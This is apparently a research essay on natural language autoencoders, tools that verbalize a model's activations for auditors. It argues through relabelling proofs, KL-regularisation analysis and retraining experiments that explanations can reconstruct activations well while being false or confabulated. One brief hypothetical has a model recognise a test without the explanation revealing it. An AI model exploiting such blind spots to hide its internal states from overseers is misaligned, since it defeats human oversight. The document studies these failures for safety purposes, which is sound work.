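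The theorems also rely on properties that explanations lack. ICA assumes independent sources, but the claims in an explanation depend on one another. For example, a text that mentions the Joseon court is more likely to mention a king. The results therefore don't apply directly to natural language autoencoders, but the method of argument can still be used. One can look for a change to the code that the decoder can undo, then ask which assumption rules it out. For a verbalizer, such a change would be a relabelling, a consistent one-to-one swap of texts that the reconstructor undoes. The assumption that rules it out would have to come from the prior.

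## Why successful reconstruction does not fix what an explanation means

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a relabelling. The idea has a forerunner in the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. In these games, a speaker observes a state and sends a signal, a listener acts on the signal, and both gain if the action suits the state. On Lewis's view, the pair's convention determines what a signal means. A harbour watchman might raise a red flag when the safe channel lies to the left and a green one when it lies to the right. Just as many ships would arrive safely under the opposite code if the pilots had learned it, so someone who knew only that number could not work out what red meant.

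Training a natural language autoencoder is a game of this form, with the verbalizer as speaker and the reconstructor as listener. The person who later reads the explanations is the stranger, who knows English and will assume the pair uses it in the ordinary way.

### Three activations and three sentences

Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of texts that a verbalizer can write, and let $\sigma$ be any bijection on it, that is, a rule that pairs every text with exactly one text and leaves none out. The relabelled verbalizer samples $z$ as before but writes $\sigma(z)$. The relabelled reconstructor first applies the inverse rule $\sigma^{-1}$ and then carries on as before. Running the two in sequence gives

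$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ \mathrm{AV})=\mathrm{AR}\circ \mathrm{AV}.$$

Each activation's reconstruction is therefore unchanged. Squared error, cosine similarity and the FVE depend only on the activations and their reconstructions, so they stay the same too.

Take three activations with two numbers each, and let $\sigma$ move each sentence one row up, with the top sentence going to the bottom:

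| Source text | Activation | Original explanation | Relabelled explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean chronicle | (1, 0) | a purge at the Joseon court | a recipe for lentil soup | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| Cookbook | (0, 1) | a recipe for lentil soup | a quarrel over a lease | (0, 1) | 0.00 |
| Solicitor's letter | (−1, 0) | a quarrel over a lease | a purge at the Joseon court | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 |

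In the first row, the relabelled verbalizer outputs "a recipe for lentil soup". The relabelled reconstructor converts this back to "a purge at the Joseon court" and returns (0.8, 0.6), the same as the original reconstructor. Both pairs have an average error of 0.40, against 0.89 for always predicting the mean, so both have an FVE of 0.55. There are six ways to assign the three sentences to the three activations, and all six have an FVE of 0.55. In one assignment all three explanations are true, in three only one is true, and in two none are true.

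A reader would soon notice if the explanation of a Korean chronicle mentioned lentil soup. Suppose instead that $\sigma$ swaps the words "Joseon" and "Ming" wherever they occur. This is a bijection because applying it twice restores the original text. The explanations would remain fluent and most of their claims would remain true, but every chronicle of the Joseon court would appear to come from China.

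Denamganaï's second proposition concerns the reader. Give someone an explanation and a lineup of accounts, one true and the rest false, and count how many of the false ones they rank below the true one. Let $J_M(\mathrm{AV})$ be the average score of a reader $M$ who works from this verbalizer's explanations. When $M$ receives $\sigma(z)$, the ranking is the same as that of someone who receives $z$ but takes it to mean what $M$ takes $\sigma(z)$ to mean. With $M\circ\sigma$ for this second reader,

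$$J_M(\sigma\circ \mathrm{AV})=J_{M\circ\sigma}(\mathrm{AV}).$$

Relabelling the explanations is therefore equivalent to keeping them the same and changing how the reader understands English. A reader's score could stay the same under every relabelling only if it didn't depend on how the reader understood the words. If the reader does rely on their meaning, some pairs have identical reconstruction scores but different lineup scores, so no FVE threshold guarantees that the reader learns anything.

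### Relabellings that training could reach

Both propositions concern which pairs could exist. As Denamganaï notes, reconstruction and readability may still go together among the pairs that training produces. No network could implement most relabellings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{2349}$ texts of 500 tokens, and an arbitrary bijection on them would require a lookup table too large to store. A reconstructor can therefore undo only relabellings that follow some compact rule.

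The paraphrase tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weak evidence against the systematic use of one term for another. Under a thorough scramble, a paraphrase of the relabelled text would map back to something unrelated, and the FVE would collapse. In the tests, it fell only slightly. However, text that exchanged "Joseon" and "Ming" would pass too. A paraphrase keeps the names, and so in effect does a French translation, so the reconstructor could still swap them back.

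Training does not always keep explanations in English, either. In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. They think enough further optimisation would probably have the same effect even with a warm start, though they have not seen this happen. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used small models and template texts whose content was fully known, and found that the reconstruction depended on some false wording in all five runs of standard training. Such wording amounts to a relabelling of some of the facts in a text, while the rest of the explanation keeps its ordinary meaning.

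### How the warm start breaks a tie

The reconstruction score is only part of what training optimises. There is also the KL penalty for moving away from the warm-start verbalizer, and a relabelling generally changes that. To see what the penalty does, hold the reconstructor fixed and consider a single activation. Let $p_0(z)$ be the probability that the warm-start verbalizer writes text $z$ for this activation, and let $r(z)$ be the reward for $z$, the negative of its squared reconstruction error. The penalties on successive tokens add up to a penalty on the whole text, so training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

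$$\sum_z q(z)\,r(z)-\beta\sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p_0(z)},\qquad \sum_z q(z)=1.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(z)$ to zero gives

$$r(z)-\beta\left(\log\frac{q(z)}{p_0(z)}+1\right)+\lambda=0,$$

and rearranging gives

$$q^*(z)=\frac{1}{C}\,p_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta},$$

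where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no other optimum. As *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows, the quantity being maximised equals $\beta\log C-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,q^*)$, and the divergence is zero only when $q=q^*$. The formula predates its use with language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory in the 2000s, and physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution.

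The ratio of two texts' probabilities is more informative than either probability alone, because $C$ cancels:

$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two texts have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the texts keep their odds from the warm start. Suppose the warm-start verbalizer prefers "Joseon" to "Ming" by 9 to 1 and the two reconstruct the activation equally well. After ideal training, the odds are still 9 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, emphasise that weakening the penalty does not change these odds, because $\beta$ has dropped out of the ratio.

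With unequal rewards, "Ming" becomes likelier than "Joseon" only if its reward is higher by more than $\beta\ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. If the reward is minus the squared error, an error lower by 0.005 (1% of a baseline error of 0.50) is enough when $\beta$ is below 0.0023. If the reward is minus the logarithm of the error, as in the original recipe, the ratio of the errors matters instead of the difference. At $\beta=0.1$, the error for "Joseon" would have to be at least 25% larger than the error for "Ming". The same reasoning applies to claims that many different texts can express. If the texts that mention Joseon and those that mention Ming have the same distribution of rewards, the total odds between the two groups stay the same.

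The complete training objective therefore distinguishes between relabelled pairs. A verbalizer that kept the 9-to-1 odds but swapped the two names would have the same reconstruction score, but a divergence of $0.8\ln 9\approx1.76$ for each such activation. The penalty favours the convention closest to the warm start.

This may be a sensible way to break the tie. The warm-start verbalizer also takes the activation as input, and it may well favor "Joseon" because of something it learned to detect there. But in that case the evidence for "Joseon" comes from the warm start, and the later success of the reconstruction does not strengthen it.

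A real network may also not reach the ideal distribution that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when $\beta$ is small and the network cannot represent this distribution, training tends to concentrate probability on fewer and fewer high-reward texts. A run might then end up with just one of two equally good texts instead of preserving their 9 to 1 odds, and the remaining text need not be the one the warm start preferred.

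### A reconstructor that adapts

The derivation held the reconstructor fixed, but in training it changes along with the verbalizer. Each update fits the reconstructor to the explanations the verbalizer is currently writing, so the reward for a word depends on how the verbalizer has been using that word.

A toy case shows what this can do. Let passages about Korea always produce the activation (1, 0) and passages about China always produce (0, 1), and let the two be equally common. The verbalizer writes either "Joseon" or "Ming", and picks the right one with probability $p$. A reconstructor that minimises squared error returns the average of the activations for which the verbalizer wrote each word. This is $(p,1-p)$ for "Joseon" and $(1-p,p)$ for "Ming". For a Korean passage, the squared error is therefore $2(1-p)^2$ with "Joseon" and $2p^2$ with "Ming", so the advantage of the right name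 is

$$2p^2-2(1-p)^2=4p-2.$$

The right name is ahead by 1.6 at $p=0.9$ and behind by 1.6 at $p=0.1$. Once either convention is established, following it earns more reward than switching to the other.

The KL penalty need not prevent this. Suppose that the warm start picks the right name nine times in ten and that $\beta=0.2$. The condition for a stable verbalizer combines the ratio formula with the advantage just calculated:

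$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln 9+\frac{4p-2}{0.2}.$$

One solution has $p$ very close to 1, and another has $p\approx0.0004$. A pair that reached the second, reversed convention would stay there and write "Ming" for Korean passages 99.96% of the time, even though the warm start clearly favors the other convention. Training that begins at $p=0.9$ goes to the first solution. The starting point here therefore affects the objective through the penalty and also determines which of the two stable conventions training reaches.

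Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how closely a reconstructor follows changes in its verbalizer while training a modified autoencoder on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. After 200 updates, the reconstructor scored 38.8 units higher than at the start on the texts the verbalizer was writing by then, but just 5.7 units higher on texts from the end of the warm start. Most of its improvement was therefore specific to the new way of writing. A frozen reconstructor, which could not adapt to the new writing, also scored higher on the later explanations than on the early ones (0.466 against 0.332), so some of the gain was in information that an outside reader of activations could use.

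### Differences in meaning that leave the average unchanged

Now suppose that the pair uses English exactly as a reader would and that the reconstructor is as good as possible. Some informative differences between explanations still make no difference to the reward. Lek and colleagues prove this for activations $H$ and predictions $u$ of length 1, for which the squared distance is $2-2H\cdot u$. Let $\mu(z)$ be the mean of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes $z$. The expected loss is $2-2\mu(z)\cdot u$, which is smallest when $u$ points in the direction of $\mu(z)$. Hence

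$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H-u\rVert^2\mid z\right]=2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert.$$

However the activations are spread out, only their mean affects the best achievable loss.

In the paper's example, an activation is equally likely to point east, west, north or south. An explanation that amounts to "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but the remaining two average to zero, so the loss is 2, the same as with no explanation. "North or south" also has a loss of 2, although it contradicts "east or west". "North or east" also rules out half of the possibilities, but its mean is (0.5, 0.5), so the loss drops to 0.59. All three explanations contain the same amount of information about the activation, but only the last improves the reconstruction.

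The formula also has a consequence beyond perfect cancellation. Suppose a verbalizer adds a detail that splits activations that shared one explanation into two groups. The average length of the two new mean vectors is at least the length of the old one, and is greater unless the new vectors point in the same direction. The added detail therefore never makes the best possible reconstruction worse on average, but it increases the reward only if the two groups' means point in different directions. We can't determine from this argument how much of what researchers care about in real activations fails this condition.

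One remedy is to train the reconstructor to do more than output a single vector. Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA gives it the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. In their example, the true activation is east, (1, 0), and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to north as to east. Without an explanation, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), a compromise with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "east or west" eliminates north, which moves the estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to below 0.01. The explanation is now rewarded for information that previously earned no reward. Lek and colleagues caution that this reward still favours whatever helps predict the activation, so unsupported wording could still be rewarded.

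### False claims that cost nothing

A claim can also be false without affecting the reconstruction. Dingeto points out that the objective gives equal scores to versions of a claim that lead to the same reconstructed vector. Suppose the reconstructor returns the same vector whether the explanation names King Jungjong or King Sejong. The two texts then have equal rewards, and by the ratio formula the odds between the two names stay at their warm-start value, even if the source text mentions only one of the kings or neither.

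Leaving the name out would not increase the verbalizer's reward either. If the verbalizer usually named somebody after the warm start, dropping the habit would increase the penalty by moving it away from the warm-start distribution. The warm-start texts may encourage this habit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues invited Claude to include specific textual examples, and Claude could read the passage. The verbalizer receives only one activation, but it learns to produce equally specific details whether or not the activation contains them.

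The 500-token limit does discourage idle claims somewhat, because they take up room that useful claims could fill. How much it discourages them depends on whether the verbalizer could produce more useful claims in their place.

### How far the parallel with disentanglement goes

The relabelling proof works like the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, but applies to texts instead of factors such as size and brightness. Both show that other codes reconstruct equally well, but not that training finds them. In both cases, choosing among the codes requires a preference that doesn't come from the reconstruction error.

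The rotation in the theorem leaves the Gaussian distribution of codes unchanged, so a variational autoencoder's penalty and reconstruction both stay the same, and the objective has the same value for both codes. For an autoencoder that writes English, the same would hold only if $\sigma$ exchanged texts that were equally likely under the warm-start verbalizer, given the activation. English has few such symmetries, so most relabellings turn likely texts into unlikely ones and incur a large penalty.

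Because text is discrete, a pair also has no obvious way to change gradually from one convention to another. A Gaussian cloud can rotate one degree at a time, and every intermediate position is equally good. In the toy case with two names, the average error is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.18 at $p=0.9$ and $p=0.1$ but 0.5 at $p=0.5$, where the names carry no information. A pair that changed its convention gradually would have to pass through this higher error, at least if it had only these two words to work with.

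The question for an explanation is whether its claims are true. Those claims aren't independent factors, so there is no list of true coordinates to recover, and "entangled" has no exact counterpart for a paragraph of English.

Finally, a verbalizer and its reconstructor start as copies of a model that already uses "Joseon" for Korea. Repeated runs from the same warm start should therefore settle on the same convention much more often than the image models did with different seeds. But this agreement would come mainly from their shared starting point, as it did for the searches that always began at (0, 0).

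### Picking out a state and describing it

An explanation can reconstruct well and still mislead without using unusual conventions. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstructor needs a text to identify an activation, which is different from describing what the activation does. In their example, an explanation first links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the activation. If so, one could delete the second part, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without making the reconstruction worse.

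Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first represents Texas and then uses it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong about that feature's role, the answer might well have stayed the same. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first phrase indicates how the model arrived at Texas. Both phrases would score equally with a reconstructor that recovered only Texas.

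An obvious objection is that the descriptive words in an explanation evidently affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed words such as "rewarded" to "penalized" in explanations, the reconstructed activation changed, and adding the difference to the model's activations changed its behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but hold that the new word merely directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. Another word that led to the same region would score equally well even if it misdescribed the state. On their account, the change in the model's behaviour tests the description, and the reconstruction score plays no part in that test.

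Evidence from deleted claims is harder to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the source text, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld attribute this ranking to how close the claims lie to the activation, with true claims tending to lie closest. That is plausible, but it implies that truth and reconstruction are correlated for claims about the text, if only noisily. The experiment did not include claims about what the model was doing, so it does not show whether the correlation extends to them. Šekrst and Geld also acknowledge that it is an idealisation to divide an explanation neatly into a part that identifies the activation and a descriptive part that contributes nothing to identifying it. For example, "Deciding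 to soften bad news" might help to locate an activation if such decisions leave a recognisable trace.

The method's design suggests that the verbalizer and reconstructor are much more constrained than either Denamganaï or Šekrst and Geld assume. Both share the English of the model they were copied from, and training uses contexts longer than the 500-token limit, so the verbalizer can't simply copy out the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that, with so little room, reporting some of the model's internal processing may be more efficient than quoting the text.

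Shared English is a good argument against the more extravagant relabellings, since two copies of a fluent model would be unlikely to start using "lentil soup" for a court purge without strong pressure to do so. Denamganaï's experiments covered two released autoencoders and showed signs of a private convention in only one. But a shared vocabulary doesn't rule out false descriptions. For example, the sentence about softening bad news could be false and still be ordinary English.

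The length limit is a weaker constraint than it looks, because 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry about 7,800 bits if every token were free to vary. The KL penalty does most to keep the text from becoming a dense code. Brevity also favours words that evoke the right region of activation space, even if they are false. For example, naming a particular Joseon king who never appears in the passage could be a short way to convey "Korean court history, formal chronicle, sixteenth century". The name would be a useful hint for the reconstructor, but a reader would take it as a statement about the passage.

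Denamganaï connects the remaining difficulty with an older problem in AI safety called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report the information another model holds when nobody can check the report independently. One reporter might state what the model's activations represent, while another states what an intelligent person would conclude from the same input. The two agree wherever people can check the answers, so training on those cases gives no reason to prefer the first. They differ when the activations represent something the person would miss, which is when an overseer most needs a reporter.

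A natural language autoencoder uses reconstruction in place of the checkable answers, but its warm start favours the second reporter. Claude writes the warm-start texts under instructions to read a passage and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Claude never receives the activation, so its answer is an informed guess. Reconstruction training can correct the guess only when the truth would produce a sufficiently different vector. Suppose the target model recognised a passage as a test, but Claude's text did not mention this. The verbalizer would then start with low odds of mentioning it. Whether training improved those odds would depend on how much the recognition altered the activation, compared with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the odds against mentioning it.

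The same problem affects any attempt to measure how often explanations are right. Denamganaï observes that an experiment which labels an account of an activation as true or false has either solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or assumed it away. Denamganaï's lineups mostly avoid this problem by using accounts that can be checked against the conversation, which excludes most claims about what the model was planning or intending.

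## Experiments that change the starting point of training

If incompatible explanations can get the same reconstruction score, an autoencoder retrained from a different warm start should produce different explanations and score about the same. In 2026, two researchers tested this on the open model Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the texts that Claude wrote for the warm start. When those texts were false, the finished autoencoder scored almost as well as a normal one, but hardly any of its claims fitted the passage. Other teams have varied the starting point for other reasons, and their results help show which parts of it persist through training.

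### What the warm start contains

In the original recipe, Claude Opus 4.5 is given a passage cut off at a random point and prompted to name the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. It must list them in order of importance and describe each in five to fifteen words. The prompt includes ten suggested kinds of feature, such as an unclosed bracket, a formal academic register, or a list with only two of its three promised items. The last feature must describe the very end of the passage.

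For the Korean chronicle that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the title needed completing and that the story was moving from the arrests to the next day's cabinet meeting. It noted the formal style, predicted quoted dialogue because earlier headings contained some, and ended with the unfinished name. All of these are remarks about the passage or guesses about how it continues.

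Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted the verbalizer to begin close to its eventual task, so they asked Claude to imagine a model's processing rather than write a plain summary. They write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and accept that this introduces unknown biases. To limit them, they drew about 95% of the material from text like that used in pretraining, such as chronicles and web pages, where Claude doesn't have to guess at an assistant's motives. They hoped the remaining biases would be more benign but did not study this carefully. The precaution also has a drawback, because auditors mostly want to examine an assistant at work, and the warm start covers that least.

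Some of Claude's habits remain after reconstruction training. Its summaries are short paragraphs with bolded topic headings, and the finished verbalizers keep this layout. Some of the verbalizers' ability also seems to come from the warm start. On one classification test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% during training.

Reconstruction training helps more on other tests. Bazzani and Mossing, whose warm-start texts came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, tracked their evaluation scores from the warm start onwards. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds. The scores for how well the explanations revealed the period of a book excerpt and how often they mentioned a plausible method behind a maths answer then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports a less encouraging result from a run on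 Qwen 3.6-27B. Reconstruction training raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but language-model judges preferred the later explanations only 54.5% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the warm start after early runs in which the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The text did not return to English as reconstruction improved.

### Two ways of praising or condemning Carthage

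Two researchers retrained the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder with Anthropic's released code, using 20,000 web documents instead of 100,000. Their normal run reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's run on the larger set. They then repeated the training with altered warm-start texts.

In the first experiment, they added a sentence adapted from the Roman senator Cato to every text: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose this opinion because Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold it. If they had used a more ordinary one, such as a love of seafood, someone could have objected that the model really held it. After the supervised stage, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence. Reconstruction training removed it from all of them within the first 100 of about 780 rounds.

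The second experiment made the addition harder to remove. Claude had to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. In one text, it compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's "legendary merchant networks". After 100 rounds, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did. At the end, two mentions remained in 1,000 explanations. Neither expressed affection, and one referred to Carthage College.

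The researchers attribute both results to the 150-token length limit in these runs. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it takes up tokens that could be used for distinguishing details. The metaphors did vary with the passage, but they used more words than necessary to convey it.

In theory, the KL penalty could preserve such a habit or the length limit could remove it, but here the length limit had a much stronger effect. A fixed slogan planted in an autoencoder through its warm start would probably not survive training. But training doesn't remove all fixed text. The bolded headings survive in the Claude autoencoders, and an explanation from the finished Qwen autoencoder still introduces its last paragraph with "Final token". Such phrases take up little room and may help the reconstructor find the information that follows.

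### A warm start made of false statements

For the third experiment, the researchers asked Claude to find the important features as usual, but then to write related statements that were all false. One passage advertised a workshop in Amsterdam on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the workshop required silk, glue, scissors and plastic. It added that the final word, "wheat", closed a digression about Japanese pottery. The digression is invented, but the passage does end with "wheat". Claude quoted the ending correctly almost every time, even though the researchers had told it to describe the ending falsely.

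| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE when given Claude's texts, after the supervised stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Verbalizer's loss in predicting Claude's texts (lower is better) | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| FVE of the finished autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible before reconstruction training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

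The reconstructor did much worse with the false texts at first, but reconstruction training closed nearly the whole gap. The remaining difference of 0.02 may not be meaningful, because a later run with the normal warm start reached only 0.67, which one of the researchers tentatively attributed to randomness in training.

To measure plausibility, the researchers took 1,000 passages that the autoencoders had not seen in training and gave each passage and its explanation to Claude Opus 4.8. The prompt asked Opus to break the explanation into claims, about one or two per sentence, and to score each from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the passage. It also told Opus to give partial credit leniently, score nonsensical claims 0, and skip any claim it couldn't check. The researchers call this measure plausibility because a claim that fits the passage may not describe what the model computed.

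Scoring nonsense as 0 treats bad writing the same as false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declines steadily over training, so some of the fall from 21% to 7.6% in the normal run may reflect worse English. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their own autoencoders, so the fall may also be specific to this small model or to the small training set. Neither point does much to explain why the finished normal run still made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other finished run, which had the same judge and training procedure. Denamganaï cites the result as evidence that explanations can allow good reconstruction without being plausible.

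Reconstruction training improved the false run by only 0.6 of a percentage point, and not steadily. The gap in plausibility between the runs narrowed from about 21 points to about 7, almost entirely because the normal run got worse.

The difference is less striking in individual explanations. One test passage recommends an exercise called Manual Resistance after a session on a squat machine, and breaks off at "with a manual exer". The two finished verbalizers wrote the following about its last token:

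| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing", about equipment for elderly and disabled people | "a book on exercise book design for rehab/recovery programs" |
| Words before the break | "requiring a lengthy exer" | "include a general exer" |
| Ending | "exer" breaks off mid-word and probably continues as "exercise routine" | "exer" is a truncated word, to be followed by something like "routine" |

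Both verbalizers recovered the general subject and the broken word, and both invented the quotation that leads up to it. The passage is not from a book and doesn't mention elderly people. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the normal explanation more likely, partly because that explanation mentioned that the exercises were combined. But a reader who relied on either explanation for details would be badly misled.

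The experiment used one small, rather dated model and a fifth of the usual documents, and even the normal run was poor. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder makes plausible claims far more often, despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so the experiment's numbers can't be applied to Anthropic's production autoencoders. But the experiment shows that two runs of the standard procedure can finish with nearly the same score even when one produces far less truthful explanations, and this could happen with the production autoencoders too. In this experiment, the starting texts determined which run's explanations were less truthful.

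Each run trained its own reconstructor on the texts its own verbalizer wrote, so the result doesn't show that one fixed reconstructor would score true and false texts equally. It is closer to the toy case with "Joseon" and "Ming", where either convention was stable once the verbalizer and reconstructor had both adopted it.

### Why the false explanations reconstruct well

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true words, above all the quoted ending. The second is that the false claims vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. They compare this with subliminal learning, in which a model told to prefer some animal writes sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers comes to prefer the same animal. Claude's false claims about textiles might likewise differ systematically from its false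 claims about cooking.

Much of what the score measures can evidently be recovered from the last few words of a passage. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the last paragraph of each of Claude's normal texts, the one about the final token, and the resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 rounds. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph from a normal explanation ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affects it. Bazzani and Mossing also trained a reconstructor on Qwen3-8B that received only the last twelve tokens of the source text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

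But twelve exact tokens are more than a verbalizer usually recovers. Bazzani and Mossing's standard autoencoder reproduces fewer than three consecutive tokens of the source on average, so the rest of its score must come from something looser than exact quotation. The last paragraph matters most, but it can also contain falsehoods, as in the Japanese pottery example, so its importance doesn't prove that its true words are responsible.

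*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* gives some support to the second explanation. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in that run's explanations had no support in the source text. Yet replacing these kinds of detail with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. On Anthropic's public checkpoints, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103. The reconstructor in that run therefore depended heavily on details that were mostly false. The test can't cleanly separate the two explanations, though, because it also replaced quotations, and some of the loss could come from damage to a correctly quoted ending.

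After the supervised stage, the verbalizer's loss in predicting texts from the activation was almost as low for Claude's false texts as for the normal ones, which surprised the researchers. This could be because the false details followed predictably from the passage, or because most of the loss came from ordinary phrasing that both sets of texts share.

The two explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. The correct ending probably accounts for most of the score, and the varying falsehoods add a little more, enough to justify including them within the 150-token limit. On this account, reconstruction training removed the sentence about Carthage because it didn't help the reconstructor, but training can keep a false detail that reliably appears with one kind of passage and not with another, because that detail does help. A direct test would be to take explanations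 from the false run, swap their opening paragraphs between unrelated passages, keep the endings, and measure how far the FVE falls.

True details might have been just as useful for reconstruction as false ones. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* tested this by adding a second reward equal to the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. The verbalizer could therefore replace many false details with true ones without worsening reconstruction. Ordinary training had provided no incentive for this change, as one would expect if it rewards true and false details equally. However, the check only matches strings, so it counts a name from the source as a success even in a false sentence, and the extra training alone may have raised the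 FVE.

### Starting from quotation or from questions

A warm start does not have to use descriptions. In a quick follow-up on the Qwen autoencoder, the warm start trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the exact tokens, but the verbalizer was bad at recovering them, so the round trip reached only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a normal run at the same stage. After reconstruction training, both runs had an FVE of 0.67.

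The quoting verbalizer had learned to write imitations. One passage, from Aristophanes, argues that people learn more from enemies than from friends, and breaks off at "it will be better for". The verbalizer produced a solemn discourse on friendship and prudence that matched the passage's tone and final words but not its argument. The experimenter had limited confidence in these results, but they add imitation as a third kind of text that gets the usual score.

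Chalnev had predicted something like this, expecting later training to reinforce whatever the verbalizer did at the outset. If it began by describing, the reconstructor would learn to work from descriptions, and if it began by guessing the original text, training would strengthen that habit. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, the warm start for Qwen3-8B consists of about 50,000 examples. Some ask about a model's behaviour and others ask for the tokens around an activation, but none is a summary of the kind Claude writes.

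Chalnev's verbalizer mostly guesses at the surrounding text. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. Its descriptions are still distinctive. When Chalnev turned 1,000 of them back into activations, the closest match was the right one 95.7% of the time. Training started without Claude's summaries, so the summaries are not the only cause of descriptions with a recognisable outline but wrong details.

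The penalty also differs. Chalnev measures the KL divergence from the unmodified Qwen model, which receives only the generated text, rather than from the warm-start verbalizer. This keeps the text fluent but can't penalize a false reading of an activation more than an equally fluent true one. The warm start therefore affects the result only by setting where training begins. The two methods also differ in the layer, the length limit and how the weights are updated, so comparing their outputs can't isolate the effect of the warm start.

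The choice of training text can also determine what a verbalizer leaves out. Chalnev first trained a verbalizer on English text only, then asked a language model to identify the source language from its descriptions. The model was right 50.7% of the time, which is close to chance. A linear probe on the same activations was right 99.5% of the time, so the activations contained the information but the verbalizer had not learned to report it. When the language model used descriptions from a version trained on several languages, its accuracy was 78.5%.

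Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared starting points for a different purpose, to build activation oracles. They took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four stages of its training and fine-tuned each copy on LatentQA's questions and answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned other models in the same way. These models had first been trained on between 16,000 and 3 million sequences to reproduce between 1 and 50 of the tokens preceding an activation.

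Every oracle that started from a verbalizer did better than one built directly on Opus 4.6. But more reconstruction training didn't consistently help, and the checkpoint taken straight after the warm start sometimes did better than later ones. The models trained to reproduce text were often just as good and took less compute to train. On one evaluation, though, those trained on 2 and 3 million sequences tried to reproduce the preceding tokens instead of answering the question. These models had been trained to reproduce text the longest, and fine-tuning with labelled answers had failed to override that training.

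Oracles are trained with labels that can correct them, but a natural language autoencoder has no labels after its warm start. Habits that survive labelled training can therefore probably survive reconstruction training too, as long as they don't make reconstruction worse. The oracle scores are somewhat uncertain, since rewording a question could shift them by about ten percentage points either way.

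### Whether repeated runs agree

All of these experiments change the content of the warm start. A milder test would change only the random seed and check whether the finished verbalizers make the same claims about the same activations. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison claim by claim.

Bazzani and Mossing come closest with a full-sized model. They trained three seeds for each of four recipes, but compared the seeds only by their total scores on each evaluation. Two verbalizers could have the same accuracy but be right about different passages. On a test of whether explanations reveal that the model has made something up, even the total scores varied so much between seeds that Bazzani and Mossing did not use that test to compare recipes.

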